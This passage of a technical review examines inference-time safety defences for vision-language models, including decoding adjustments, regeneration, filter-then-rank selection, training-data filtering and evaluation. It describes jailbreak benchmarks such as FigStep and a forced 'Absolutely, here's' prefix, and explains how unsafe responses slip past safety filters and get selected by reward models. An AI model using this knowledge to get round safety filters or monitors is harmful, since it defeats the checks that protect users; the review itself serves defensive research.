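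Ghosal and colleagues argue that a defence at this stage has an advantage over safety training because it acts after the attacker has chosen a prompt. (Their formulas reverse this order and have the defender commit first, which can never be better for the defender.) The advantage is real for a single request. But an attacker who can try again can look for prompts on which the reward model gives harmful text a high score, and they acknowledge that the reward model may itself be open to attack.

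*Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafeCoDe, which adjusts only about the first five tokens of a response. A judge VLM receives the question, the picture and a caption from a stronger model, and labels the request safe or unsafe. SafeCoDe raises the scores of tokens that usually begin a refusal if the label is "unsafe" and lowers them if it is "safe".

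Lowering them helps against over-refusal, which a safety prefix can only make worse. But it also makes the judge's mistakes more dangerous, because when the judge misses a hazard, SafeCoDe suppresses a refusal that the VLM might have given without any defence. The adjustment also ends after a few tokens, so a response could still turn harmful after "However".

SafeCoDe also tries to make the VLM rely more on the picture. It runs the VLM on the real picture and a noisy copy, then subtracts a multiple of the noisy copy's token scores from the real picture's, which favours words that depend on what the picture shows. With this step alone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on MSSBench's unsafe cases rose from 14.51% to 29.11% in tasks for a household robot or similar assistant, but only from 7.33% to 9.51% in ordinary chat.

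### Removing only the unsafe tokens

Immune changes the probabilities of all its candidate tokens, even when every one of them would lead to a safe answer. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, try to avoid such needless changes. Their method estimates the value of each token, which is the probability that the finished response will be safe if the model chooses that token and continues normally. It then removes every token whose value *V* is below a threshold *c* and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged:

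new P(token) = P(token) / *Z* if *V*(token) ≥ *c*, and 0 otherwise

In the harmful example above, a threshold of 0.5 would remove "Sure". If the request is instead harmless and the two tokens have values of 0.80 and 0.95, the filter leaves their probabilities at 80% and 20%. Immune's formula, with these values as *Q* and an α of 0.2, would change the probabilities to 65% and 35% without benefiting the user.

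The team proves a limit on how often the filter disturbs a response that would have been safe anyway. If *p* is the probability that the model answers a given prompt safely, then:

share of safe responses disturbed ≤ *c*/(1 − *c*) × average of (1 − *p*)/*p*

With *p* = 0.9 for every prompt and *c* = 0.5, the filter would change at most 11% of safe responses. With *p* = 0.5, the limit rises to 100%, which any filter would meet. The guarantee is therefore useful for ordinary traffic, but not for prompts that the model usually answers unsafely.

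The proof also assumes exact values, but in practice a small network estimates them from the model's internal state. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold using a calibration set of safe responses. They record the lowest value each response reaches and choose a threshold that few enough responses fall below. With 1,000 responses and a 5% limit on flagging safe ones, at most 49 may fall below it. The limit holds even if the estimates are poor, but only for traffic like the calibration set. Poor estimates force a lower threshold, which lets more unsafe text through.

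The tests used text-only models. The table shows the share of responses that a judge model labelled harmless on three datasets. It compares the filter with controlled decoding, which uses the same kind of formula as Immune. The last column shows the share of safe responses that the filter's setting allowed it to disturb.

| Dataset | No defence | Controlled decoding | Value filter | Allowed disturbance |
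|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% | 45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% | 65% |

The filter was safer on all three, but only at settings that allow a lot of needless intervention. Controlled decoding ran at the weakest of the five strengths the team tried elsewhere. The team chose the settings to aim for a similar level of safety with both methods, but the table still isn't evidence that the filter is both safer and gentler.

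Tests over a range of settings provide better evidence. At similar levels of safety, the filter's responses stayed closer to the original model's than the other methods' responses did, and were about as helpful or slightly more helpful. Llama-3.1-8B both labelled the training data for the value estimates and judged the results, so the safety gains could be somewhat inflated.

To use the filter with a VLM, an operator would have to train the value network on that VLM's internal states, using training data that includes images. Like Zhang and colleagues' probes, the network could perform poorly on new kinds of traffic.

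### Trying again

The simplest repair is to have the VLM answer again and check the new response. Ji and colleagues tested this with Beaver-Guard-V, the guard model they trained on BeaverTails-V. They measured attack success after up to five rounds of filtering and regeneration.

| VLM | No rounds | One round | Three rounds | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.2% | 39.8% | 31.6% | 28.1% |
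| Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.6% | 27.5% | 25.8% | 24.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | 34.3% | 22.0% | 17.3% | 15.4% |

The paper reports an average safety improvement of 40.9% after five rounds, which matches the average relative reduction in attack success across the three models. The average absolute reduction was only 16.2 percentage points, and between 15.4% and 28.1% of attacks still succeeded.

Five extra attempts should have reduced attack success further. In a separate test, Beaver-Guard-V had a recall of 90% and flagged 21% of safe items. If it had been as accurate here and the attempts had been independent, five rounds would have cut attack success to about 13%, 6% and 7%. The guard may have missed more than 10% of the harmful responses in this test. The attempts are also unlikely to be independent, because a VLM that answers a request harmfully once will often do so again. Qwen2-VL-7B improved by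 5.1 points in the first round and by only 2.6 over the other four.

Repeating the same request mostly adds delay, so an operator who uses regeneration should change something between attempts, for example by adding a safety prefix after the first failure. One advantage of regeneration over blocking is that a false positive may only delay the answer. This matters a lot with a guard that flags a fifth of safe responses.

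### When every option is unsafe

Sooner or later, a request will come in for which the VLM produces nothing acceptable. The methods handle this differently:

| Method | What happens if every option is unsafe |
|---|---|
| ETA | Keeps the highest-scoring of the five sentences and continues |
| ECSO | Returns the answer based on the caption |
| GuardAlign | Returns its only response |
| Immune | Draws one of the *k* tokens, with higher-reward tokens more likely |
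| Value-filtered decoding | Takes the token with the highest estimated value |
| Filtering and regeneration | Tries again until the rounds run out |

None of these steps guarantees a safe response, so the operator should add a fixed refusal as a last step. ETA needs no extra scoring to decide whether to use the refusal, because the reward it computes at the last sentence already covers the complete response. The pipeline only has to compare that reward with the 0.06 threshold.

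That comparison is a weak check, though, because the search already picked sentences for high reward. An unsafe response that scores well can pass it, and drawing more candidates can make this more likely. A separate guard model that receives the picture, the question and the rewritten response would be a better final check.

A sentence-level method can also cut a response short instead of replacing it with a full refusal. If all five candidates for the fourth sentence are unsafe, the pipeline can end the response after the third. The user would still get the safe sentences, such as a short refusal and one piece of advice. This is harder with token-level methods, which may run out of safe options in the middle of a sentence.

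The final check need not cause many unnecessary refusals if it applies only to rewritten responses. ETA's gate flagged about 0.34% of the harmless questions in TextVQA. If a guard then wrongly flagged 21% of the rewritten answers, as Beaver-Guard-V did with safe items in its own test, about 0.07% of harmless requests would end in a refusal. The true figure could be higher, since the guard may well make more errors on questions that the first two checks wrongly flagged.

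## Filtering candidates and ranking the survivors

A pipeline can avoid many repairs by generating several complete responses at the start and returning one that is already acceptable. The simplest version generates N responses, discards every response the safety classifier flags, and returns the survivor with the highest reward. If none survive, it returns a fixed refusal. *Safety Game* (2025) points out that many production systems already generate several candidates and then filter or rank them.

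Drawing more candidates makes a needless refusal less likely. If 68% of candidates pass the filter, a single draw ends in a refusal 32% of the time, while five independent draws all fail only 0.3% of the time. The reward model can then pick the most useful survivor, but it can also pick an unsafe response that the filter missed.

### Two steps or one sum

The pipeline could instead combine the two scores and keep the candidate with the highest total. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) does this with the scores of a reward model and a cost model. The combined score is in effect:

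score = reward − λ × max(0, cost − limit)

A response within the cost limit keeps its full reward, and a response over the limit loses λ times the excess. Suppose an unsafe response has a reward of 9 and exceeds the limit by 0.4, and a safe response has a reward of 5. With λ = 5, the unsafe response scores 7 and ranks first. With λ = 20, it scores 1 and the safe response ranks first.

A large enough penalty makes the sum behave like a filter. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and λ is above 25, no response that exceeds the limit by 0.4 or more can outscore one within the limit, but a response that exceeds it by only 0.1 still can. With 10 candidates, the paper reports over 90% safe responses, compared with 60% for an earlier method, Safe RLHF.

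Filtering is easier to reason about than adding safety and reward scores, because a high reward cannot restore a response that the filter has rejected. A filter also shows when every candidate has failed, whereas choosing the highest sum always selects one. ETA's sentence-level search has this problem because it chooses by a sum. The sum's one advantage is that it can distinguish a clearly safe response from one that barely passes.

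A third rule, from *Safety Game*, chooses at random between candidates and a safe fallback, with probabilities that maximise helpfulness while keeping the risk within a cap for each prompt. If a useful answer had a 10% risk, the fallback 2% and the cap were 4%, the pipeline could return the useful answer up to a quarter of the time. None of these rules helps when the safety score is wrong.

### How ranking can select the filter's mistakes

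Suppose 30% of the VLM's responses to a request are unsafe, and the filter passes 5% of the unsafe responses and 95% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 15 unsafe and 665 safe ones survive, so 2.2% of the survivors are unsafe.

If the pipeline picks a survivor at random, the user gets an unsafe response 2.2% of the time, however many candidates there are. A reward model that always scores unsafe responses higher picks one whenever at least one has survived. With *m* survivors, the probability of this is:

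P(unsafe) = 1 − (1 − 0.022)^*m*

| Survivors | Reward always prefers unsafe | Random choice | Reward always prefers safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 4 | 8.5% | 2.2% | Almost 0% |
| 16 | 30% | 2.2% | Almost 0% |
| 64 | 76% | 2.2% | Almost 0% |

Getting 16 survivors takes about 24 candidates on average, and getting 64 takes about 94. The filter is equally accurate in every row, so the whole difference comes from the ranking.

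The pipeline can return an unsafe response that passes the safety filter. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) calls this failure safety hacking. It is more likely when the reward model gives compliant responses higher scores. For example, if a user asks how to carry out a car attack, the filter might pass several refusals and one plan in innocent-sounding language. The reward model could then rank the plan first because it is the only response that does what the user asked.

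The worst case depends on some strong assumptions, mainly that the reward model always ranks the unsafe response above safe ones. The last column of the table shows how much the result changes if the model always ranks it below them. Real reward models are somewhere in between.

The example also treats the filter's mistakes as independent, although a filter that misses one unsafe response to a request will probably miss similar ones. Suppose it missed every unsafe response to 5% of requests, because it didn't recognise that kind of harm, and caught every unsafe response to the rest. It would still miss 5% of unsafe responses overall, but the worst case could never exceed 5%, even with thousands of candidates.

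The 30% is also high for ordinary traffic. If the VLM almost never gives an unsafe answer to a request, drawing more answers does little harm.

At low risk levels, cutting the filter's misses to a fifth lets the pipeline rank about five times as many candidates at the same worst-case risk. If the filter passed 1% of unsafe responses instead of 5%, the worst-case risk would be 7% with 16 survivors and 25% with 64.

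### What happened with 256 candidates

Wachi and colleagues tested filter-then-rank selection on a text-only model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took 893 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench, HarmBench and AdvBench benchmarks and set aside 179 for calibration. They sampled 256 responses to each prompt.

Llama Guard 3 filtered the responses, keeping those it gave at least a 95% probability of being safe. Beaver's reward model then ranked the remaining responses. It scores helpfulness, and its developers trained a separate cost model for harm. A third model, the HarmBench classifier, checked whether the selected responses were unsafe, so that the evaluation did not rely on the filter.

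The team compared nine values of N, the number of candidates, doubling from 1 to 256. They reused the same saved responses for every value and averaged the results over 100 random orderings. The share of unsafe responses among those that passed the filter rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with the best of 256.

They then replaced only the ranker, swapping Beaver for Skywork-Reward-V2. The unsafe rate at N = 256 was 6.8%, so a longer search made the system safer. Skywork-Reward-V2 had also done very well on RewardBench 2's safety test.

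To find out where the unsafe responses came from, the team separated two cases. In one, every survivor was unsafe, so any ranker would have returned an unsafe response. In the other, at least one survivor was safe, but an unsafe one had a higher reward.

| Ranker, N = 256 | No safe survivor | Unsafe survivor outranked a safe one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 1.6% | 11.7% | 13.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 1.6% | 5.3% | 6.8% |

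(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.) A perfect ranker would have reduced the rate to 1.6%. Drawing more candidates therefore gave the pipeline many more chances to return a safe response, but it missed most of them with Beaver as the ranker and used only some of them even with Skywork-Reward-V2.

The team repeated the test with another filter, ShieldGemma, and the Beaver ranker. The unsafe rate rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, a smaller increase that the team treats only as supporting evidence. These rates leave out prompts for which no response survived, whose share fell from 14.2% to 1.3% at N = 256. If those prompts count as safe, the share of all prompts that ended in an unsafe response rose from about 10.4% to 14.6%.

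With ShieldGemma as the filter, when safe and unsafe responses both survived, Beaver ranked an unsafe one first 35% of the time. This implies that both kinds survived on about 39% of the prompts that weren't blocked. In the worst case, a ranker that always put an unsafe response first would therefore have had an unsafe rate of about 40%, nearly three times Beaver's.

The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, and the team doesn't treat it as ground truth. Llama Guard may have been right, and HarmBench wrong, about some of the unsafe responses. But this probably doesn't explain the difference between the two rankers, because both chose from the same labelled responses.

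Beaver's average reward for the selected responses rose with N, but the average grade from GPT-5-mini, which used a rubric that scored unsafe or useless responses as zero, fell. An operator who monitors only the reward could therefore believe that a longer search is improving the responses when it is making them worse.

### Why the highest scores matter

With many candidates, the ranker picks a response from the very top of the reward distribution, so safety hacking depends on whether safe or unsafe survivors are more common there. The filter's accuracy and the ranker's average accuracy are therefore not enough to predict it.

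For a reward level *t*, let A be the probability that a single candidate is safe, passes the filter and scores above *t*. Let B be the same probability for an unsafe candidate. Wachi and colleagues prove that:

P(unsafe response wins) ≥ (1 − A)^N − (1 − A − B)^N

The right-hand side is the probability that at least one unsafe survivor scores above *t* and no safe survivor does, in which case an unsafe response ranks first. If safe responses never score above *t* and B is 1%, an unsafe response ranks first at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates and at least 99% of the time with 500.

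More generally, suppose there is a reward level, which can rise with N, above which the expected number of safe survivors stays near zero while the expected number of unsafe ones keeps growing. The probability of returning an unsafe response then approaches 100% as N grows. This can happen however rarely the filter errs. If 0.1% of candidates are unsafe responses that pass the filter and outscore every safe one, about 3,000 candidates give a 95% chance of returning an unsafe response. The filter and the reward model could both look excellent on average because they misjudge so few responses.

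The theorem shows what can go wrong in a very long search, but few operators would draw 3,000 candidates. With 16, the risk in this example is only 1.6%.

In the team's simulation, the effect of a larger N depended on how the reward model's errors on unsafe responses compared with its errors on safe ones. Of the candidates, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter rejected the rest. The unsafe responses had a lower true value, but the reward model's errors on them were five times as large as on the safe ones. The share of unsafe selections rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. When the team made the errors equally large for both groups, the share fell to zero by 32 candidates.

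A reward model can easily make larger errors on unsafe responses that pass the safety classifier. These are unusual responses that the classifier has already misclassified, and the reward model's training data may have included few like them.

### Limiting the ranker's influence

Wachi and colleagues propose a remedy called constrained pessimistic sampling. It picks a survivor at random but gives those with higher rewards better odds. The pipeline first clips the rewards to a fixed range, so that one extreme score can't dominate. For a survivor with reward *r*, it then calculates:

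weight = max(0, (*r* − λ) / β)

Here β is a setting that the operator chooses, and λ is whatever number makes the average weight 1. Each survivor's probability is its weight divided by the number of survivors. For four survivors with rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3:

| Reward | Highest reward wins | β = 1 | β = 10 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 21% | 25% |
| 1 | 0% | 8% | 24% | 25% |
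| 2 | 0% | 33% | 26% | 25% |
| 3 | 100% | 58% | 29% | 25% |

The benefit is a limit on the risk that doesn't depend on N. No weight can exceed 1 plus the width of the reward range divided by β. If the width equals β, each survivor is at most twice as likely to win as under random choice. In the example with 2.2% unsafe survivors, the unsafe rate therefore can't exceed 4.4%, even with a reward model that always prefers unsafe responses. (The general bound that the team derives would give 16.9% here, but the cap on the weights, which appears in their own proof, gives the tighter limit.)

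In the simulation, the unsafe rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% with β = 1. With β = 0.02, which comes close to always taking the highest reward, the rate reached 15.2% at 8,192 candidates.

With the language model and Beaver, the method stayed closer to random choice than plain ranking did. But with Skywork-Reward-V2 at N = 256, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for plain ranking. Weakening a ranker that favours safe responses loses some of its benefit. The method also can't identify which survivors are unsafe, so it doesn't reduce the unsafe share that the filter let through.

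An operator should therefore find a good ranker first. They can save a few hundred responses per request, have a judge label them, and simulate different values of N without generating more. If the unsafe rate falls as N grows, plain ranking is the better choice up to the largest N tested. If the rate rises, the operator can replace the reward model, use fewer candidates, or choose among the survivors at random.

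### From text models to VLMs

Wachi and colleagues tested no VLMs. Their result carries over only if the filter passes some unsafe responses to requests with images, which is very likely. When He and colleagues tested guards on whether to release or withhold a response, JudiAct had a macro-F1 of 87.68% and GuardReasoner-VL 7B had 77.74%. Both guards therefore made mistakes, but macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for the two labels, so it doesn't show how many of those mistakes let unsafe responses through.

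For ranking to improve safety, the VLM also has to give both safe and unsafe responses to the same request. If it always describes the harmful act or always refuses, ranking the responses won't yield a safer one. Whether its responses vary in this way depends on the model, the request and how much randomness the operator allows in generation.

Finally, the reward model has to score unsafe survivors above safe ones near the top of its range. A text-only reward model may well do this when the harm is in the picture, as in FigStep. A text-only filter would make matters worse because it wouldn't receive the picture either and would pass the same responses. A filter that receives the picture should help even if the reward model doesn't receive it.

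The mathematics also assumes that the pipeline draws complete responses independently and filters them once. ETA's sentence-level search violates this assumption because each choice affects the next. Wachi and colleagues suggest that repeatedly steering towards high scores could amplify the filter's errors more strongly, but they didn't test this.

### Stopping at the first acceptable response

Instead of generating all N candidates before choosing, the pipeline can draw them one at a time and return the first that passes the safety filter. Einbinder and colleagues use this method for single tokens and point out that the first accepted candidate is an exact random sample from everything the filter would accept. The same holds for complete responses, so returning the first survivor carries the same risk as choosing one at random. In the example above, the unsafe rate stays at 2.2%, and the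 pipeline needs about 1.5 draws on average.

However, the user gets an average survivor instead of the best one. The pipeline could improve on this by also requiring a minimum reward. If 90% of unsafe survivors and 60% of safe ones reach that minimum, the unsafe rate rises from 2.2% to 3.3%, but it stays there however long the search runs because the threshold is fixed. Taking the highest-reward survivor of N would favour unsafe responses more as N grows.

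Rho and Lee combine early stopping with ranking in a method called best of mini-N. It draws candidates in small batches and, after each batch, returns the best response so far if its reward is high enough. If the budget runs out first, the operator can choose to return either the best response found or none.

The method has two modes. The fast mode stops when the best reward is above zero, the point at which their reward model counts a response as acceptable. The cautious mode raises the threshold as the number of candidates grows, because the highest of many noisy scores is likely to be an overestimate. Its threshold τ for N candidates satisfies:

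F(τ)^N = F(0)

F(*r*) is the share of responses to hard prompts that score *r* or less. The formula sets the threshold so that N such responses are as likely to all fail as a single response is with a threshold of zero. In the test, the threshold rose from 0.260 for 4 candidates to 0.748 for 32.

These thresholds may be unreliable. Rho and Lee called a prompt hard if a statistical test on 150 responses suggested that fewer than 5% of the model's responses were acceptable. With their settings, a prompt met this test only if at most one of the 150 scored above zero. The threshold for 32 candidates therefore depends on roughly the top 0.02% of scores, which could be only a few responses.

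The method was tested with a very small text model that continued film reviews. A sentiment classifier was used in place of human judgment, and continuations it classified as positive counted as acceptable. The table compares best-of-32 with two batches of 16, and the counts in each row come from 2,000 cases.

| Method | Unacceptable responses accepted | Acceptable responses rejected | Average time |
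|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 210 | 74 | 7.98 s |
| Fast mode | 225 | 73 | 6.16 s |
| Cautious mode | 63 | 548 | – |

The pipeline accepted 104 unacceptable responses with a single candidate, and ranking 32 candidates doubled that number. Average response quality also rose, which could easily hide the increase in false acceptances.

The fast mode took 22% less time and made slightly more mistakes. The cautious mode cut false acceptances by 70%, but it rejected about a third of the acceptable responses. Compared with best-of-32, it rejected about three more acceptable responses for each false acceptance it prevented. That may suit a service that can pass difficult questions to a person, but it is a poor trade for a general assistant, whose users would get many needless refusals.

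The reward measured only sentiment here, so neither mode is a safety filter. In a VLM pipeline, the safety classifier should still check a response before the reward threshold can stop the search.

### Choosing training data

Developers also use this kind of selection to build training data. They generate responses, keep those that a safety classifier accepts, and train a model on them. Any response the classifier wrongly accepts becomes part of the training data, where it can affect many later answers.

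Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, used this method to restore refusals in text-only reasoning models. Each model generated its own training data. The team added an instruction to harmful prompts, saying that the prompt was harmful and the model should refuse, and left harmless prompts unchanged. They then removed the responses that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe.

| Model | Removed, harmful prompts | Removed, harmless prompts |
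|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.84% | 1.07% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.29% | 0.93% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.35% | 0.63% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.16% | 0.74% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 12.86% | 11.01% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 2.93% | 2.69% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.48% | 0.81% |

A low removal rate doesn't prove that the remaining data is clean, because the filter may have missed many unsafe responses. For Qwen3-0.6B, suppose every removed response to a harmful prompt was unsafe. If the filter caught 95% of unsafe responses, about 0.3% of the remaining ones would be unsafe. If it caught only 70%, 2.2% would be.

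After training, Qwen3-8B's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench fell from 35.05% to 9.14%. Llama Guard 3 had both filtered the training data and judged the responses, so the model could have learned to satisfy that particular guard. To test this, Lee and colleagues filtered the data with WildGuard instead and kept Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The rate was 9.63%, so the improvement doesn't depend on using the same model for both jobs. The two guards could still share some blind spots, and the team acknowledges that the filter limits the quality of the data.

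Filtering too strictly can also make the training data worse. In a comparison without the refusal instruction, the team drew five responses per prompt and kept the prompt only if all five passed. A prompt that the model answers safely 95% of the time has a 77% chance of staying in the data, while one that it answers safely half the time has a 3% chance. The model therefore learns mostly from prompts it already handles well. For Qwen3-8B, the average of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate rose from 19.6% to 21.3%. With the refusal instruction and the ordinary filter, it fell to 4.5%.

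Lee and colleagues drew one response per prompt in their main method and didn't rank by reward, so safety hacking couldn't amplify the filter's errors, but it could if a developer added a ranker. In the earlier example, choosing a random survivor for each prompt would make 2.2% of the training responses unsafe, while choosing the top-ranked of 16 survivors could raise this to as much as 30%. For prompts that are likely to produce unsafe responses, a developer should choose randomly among the survivors unless tests show that the ranker favours safe ones. When the training data is for a VLM, the filter also needs to receive the picture, or the VLM may learn to give harmful answers that a text-only filter couldn't recognise.

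## Testing safety and usefulness

An operator should measure both the rate of unsafe responses and the needless refusals that filtering adds, using the same version of the pipeline and the same thresholds. Either measure means little alone, because a pipeline can reach an unsafe rate of zero by refusing everything, or add no needless refusals by never intervening.

### A test plan

| Requests | What to measure |
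|---|---|
| Harmful requests with pictures | Share of final responses that are unsafe |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | Share refused, and share answered with important details missing |
| Ordinary tasks with short answers | Accuracy |
| Ordinary tasks with long answers | How often the final answer is worse than the VLM's own draft |
| All of these, with one stage removed at a time | Change in each measure |

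ETA's unsafe rate fell when Ding and colleagues removed either of its two checks, because the full system intervenes only when both flag a draft.

Testing should include a run with a fixed refusal in place of the rewriting step. Any unsafe responses left in that run are drafts that the checks missed. If the full pipeline produces more unsafe responses, the difference comes from unsafe rewrites. A pipeline that ranks several candidates should be tested with the number it will use in deployment, because safety hacking can raise the unsafe rate as that number grows.

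### Three sets of harmful requests

The ETA and GuardAlign papers share most of their safety tests. SPA-VL is mainly a training set, with 93,300 preference pairs in six categories of harm. Its test set has 530 requests, 265 labelled Harm and 265 labelled Help. The text of most Harm requests is openly harmful.

MM-SafetyBench has 1,680 requests in 13 categories. Both teams used the version in which the harmful words appear under the picture instead of in the typed question.

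FigStep puts the whole harmful request in the picture as text. Both papers give its size as 520, but ETA's unsafe rates on it are all multiples of 0.2%, which fits 500 requests. (They give 500 for AdvBench, where ETA's rates fit 520, so the two sizes are probably swapped.)

These sets test openly harmful questions and harmful words in pictures fairly well, but they are a poor test of requests like the one about spoiled food, where the picture and the question are harmful only together.

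### ECSO, ETA and GuardAlign compared

The table shows the unsafe rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The added instruction tells the model to begin with "Absolutely, here's".

| Test | No defence | ECSO | ETA | GuardAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPA-VL Harm | 46.04% | 23.40% | 16.98% | 10.31% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 40.46% | 15.89% | 15.83% | 9.65% |
| FigStep | 58.60% | 37.40% | 7.80% | 3.40% |
| FigStep, added instruction | 62.00% | 59.00% | 22.60% | 15.30% |
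| Noise picture, added instruction | 97.50% | 95.00% | 22.50% | 15.00% |

GuardAlign has the lowest rate in every row, but the figures in the other three columns probably come from earlier tests. Zhu and colleagues' figures for those columns match the ETA paper's to two decimal places. ETA samples its rewritten sentences, so a new run would be unlikely to reproduce its figures exactly. If the team copied the figures, some of GuardAlign's lead could come from differences in set-up. GuardAlign's 10.31% doesn't correspond to a whole number of responses out of 265, so it may be an average over several runs.

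ETA's lead over ECSO depends on the test and the VLM. On MM-SafetyBench, the two differ by about one response in 1,680. On FigStep with the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B, ECSO had a lower unsafe rate than ETA, at 15.00% compared with 22.60%.

Both teams also tested Llama 3.2 11B Vision, a 2024 model whose safety training covered images. Without a defence, its unsafe rate was 7.17% on SPA-VL Harm and 41.60% on FigStep. ETA reduced these rates to 2.64% and 8.20%, and GuardAlign reduced them to 1.25% and 3.50%. On SPA-VL Harm, ETA reduced the number of unsafe responses from 19 to 7. These counts are so small that the test is of limited use for comparing defences on safer models.

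Safety training also did well without a filter. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of LLaVA-1.5-7B with extra safety training, and its unsafe rate on SPA-VL Harm was 12.96%, lower than ETA's 16.98%. Adding GuardAlign lowered the rate to 9.37%. Operators who can retrain the VLM therefore have reason to include a retrained version in their comparison.

### Judge models and string matching

All of these rates come from a guard model called MD-Judge. Many older papers instead use string matching, which searches each response for phrases such as "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "illegal". A response with any listed phrase counts as safe, and one with none counts as a successful attack. The two methods give very different results on SPA-VL Harm:

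| Defence | Unsafe, judge model | Successful attacks, string matching |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.04% | 72.45% |
| ECSO | 23.40% | 53.96% |
| ETA | 16.98% | 38.87% |
| GuardAlign | 10.31% | 32.71% |

The order is the same, but string matching gives higher rates because it counts every harmless answer without a listed phrase as a successful attack. For example, a response that suggests a legal alternative could fail because it contains no apology.

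The list also includes "as an ai", and ETA's rewritten responses all open with "As an AI assistant,", so string matching counts every one of them as safe, whatever follows. The 103 responses it counts as unsafe must therefore be drafts that ETA did not rewrite. The judge labelled 45 of ETA's 265 final responses unsafe, so at least 58 of those 103 were safe by its labels.

String matching also misses harmful responses. On FigStep with the added instruction, the judge labelled 104 of the 500 responses from LLaVA-1.5-13B with ETA unsafe, while string matching counted 34. At least 70 of the responses the judge labelled unsafe therefore contained a listed phrase.

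The choice of evaluation method can reverse a result. On AdvBench with the same added instruction, ECSO lowered LLaVA-1.5-13B's unsafe rate from 96.92% to 86.35% as scored by the judge, but raised its attack success rate from 34.43% to 43.27% as measured by string matching. Ding and colleagues consider string matching less accurate and report it only as a secondary measure. It can find obvious refusals with little computation, but it measures harm poorly.

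The "helpful score" given by GPT-4-Turbo rose from 7.64 without a defence to 8.50 with ETA and 8.63 with GuardAlign, but this score partly measures harmlessness. Operators should therefore have the judge model score safety and helpfulness separately.

### Why the judge must differ from the filter

If the same model filters and judges the responses, with the same threshold and input, the results won't show its mistakes. Suppose 30% of drafts are unsafe, and the filter replaces 80% of those with refusals. The true unsafe rate is then 6%, but the measured rate would be zero, because the model would pass the same unsafe responses as a judge that it passed as a filter.

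Even if the judge is a different model from the filter, it may miss the same harms. MD-Judge is fine-tuned from a text-only language model, and ETA's reward model also takes only text, so both could miss harm that depends on the picture. The judge should receive the picture, the question and the response, even if the filter doesn't.

He and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B, a judge that takes images, for some of the scores in their nine-benchmark test. The VLM that answered the requests and the guard JudiAct also belong to the Qwen3-VL family, so the judge may share some of their mistakes. A second judge from another developer would help check for this.

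People should also label a random sample of the final responses, including ones that the judge called safe. The operator can then correct for the judge's errors:

true unsafe rate = (measured rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

If 6% of responses are unsafe, a judge with 90% recall that wrongly flags 5% of safe responses would flag 10.1% of all responses. Subtracting the false positive rate from this figure and dividing by recall minus the false positive rate gives the true rate: (10.1 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 6%. The judge's error rates must be measured on responses like those in the test, because filtered responses are often harder to judge than unfiltered ones.

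### How much could be chance

For an unsafe rate *p* measured on *n* requests, the 95% margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

ETA's 16.98% on 265 requests has a margin of error of 4.5 points either way, so a similar set of requests could easily have given 13% or 21%. GuardAlign's 10.31% has a margin of about 3.7 points.

GuardAlign's lead over ETA is 6.7 points, with a margin of 5.8 if the two results are independent. The lead is probably real, but it could be less than one point. ETA's lead over ECSO is 6.4 points with a margin of 6.8, so on this test alone it could be due to chance. ETA's much larger lead on FigStep is better evidence. To detect a difference between true rates of 17% and 10% about 80% of the time, an operator would need to test each defence on about 410 harmful requests.

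Comparing two defences request by request can require fewer test requests than comparing their total rates of unsafe responses. For example, one defence might give 45 unsafe responses and another 27 on the same requests. If all 27 are on requests where the first defence also failed, the first did worse on 18 requests and better on none, which would almost never happen by chance. If both failed on only five of the same requests, the first did worse on 40 and better on 22, a gap that chance would produce about 3% of the time. Readers can't make this comparison when a paper publishes only total rates.

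Results from small attack sets need the most caution. The ETA paper highlights a fall in the unsafe response rate from 100% to 12.5% on LLaVA-1.5-13B, for the attack that combines a noise picture with the added instruction. If the set has 40 requests, judging by the reported rates, 12.5% is five unsafe responses. The 95% Wilson interval, which works better for small samples than the formula above, then runs from about 5.5% to 26%. The fall is far too large to be chance, but the remaining risk is very uncertain. The set also seems to use a single noise picture, so the result is weak evidence of how ETA would handle others.

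### Harmless requests that look harmful

*MOSSBench* (2024) tests whether VLMs refuse harmless requests because something in them looks dangerous. In one scenario, a picture of a child playing with a handgun has the hashtag "#GunSafety", and the user asks for a social media post promoting the message. Human and GPT graders check whether each response is a refusal.

Liu and colleagues combined MOSSBench with MSSBench to test SafeCoDe. MSSBench pairs a harmless-looking question with either a safe or a dangerous scene. The table shows some of their results for Qwen3-VL-32B, and the MSSBench figures are from ordinary chat.

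| Defence | Correct in dangerous scenes | Correct in safe scenes | MOSSBench requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.77% | 95.25% | 23.67% |
| Self-Examination | 16.25% | 95.14% | 11.00% |
| AdaShield-Adapt | 31.83% | 81.74% | 37.00% |
| DPP | 55.43% | 70.95% | 37.33% |
| SafeCoDe | 36.96% | 93.98% | 6.33% |

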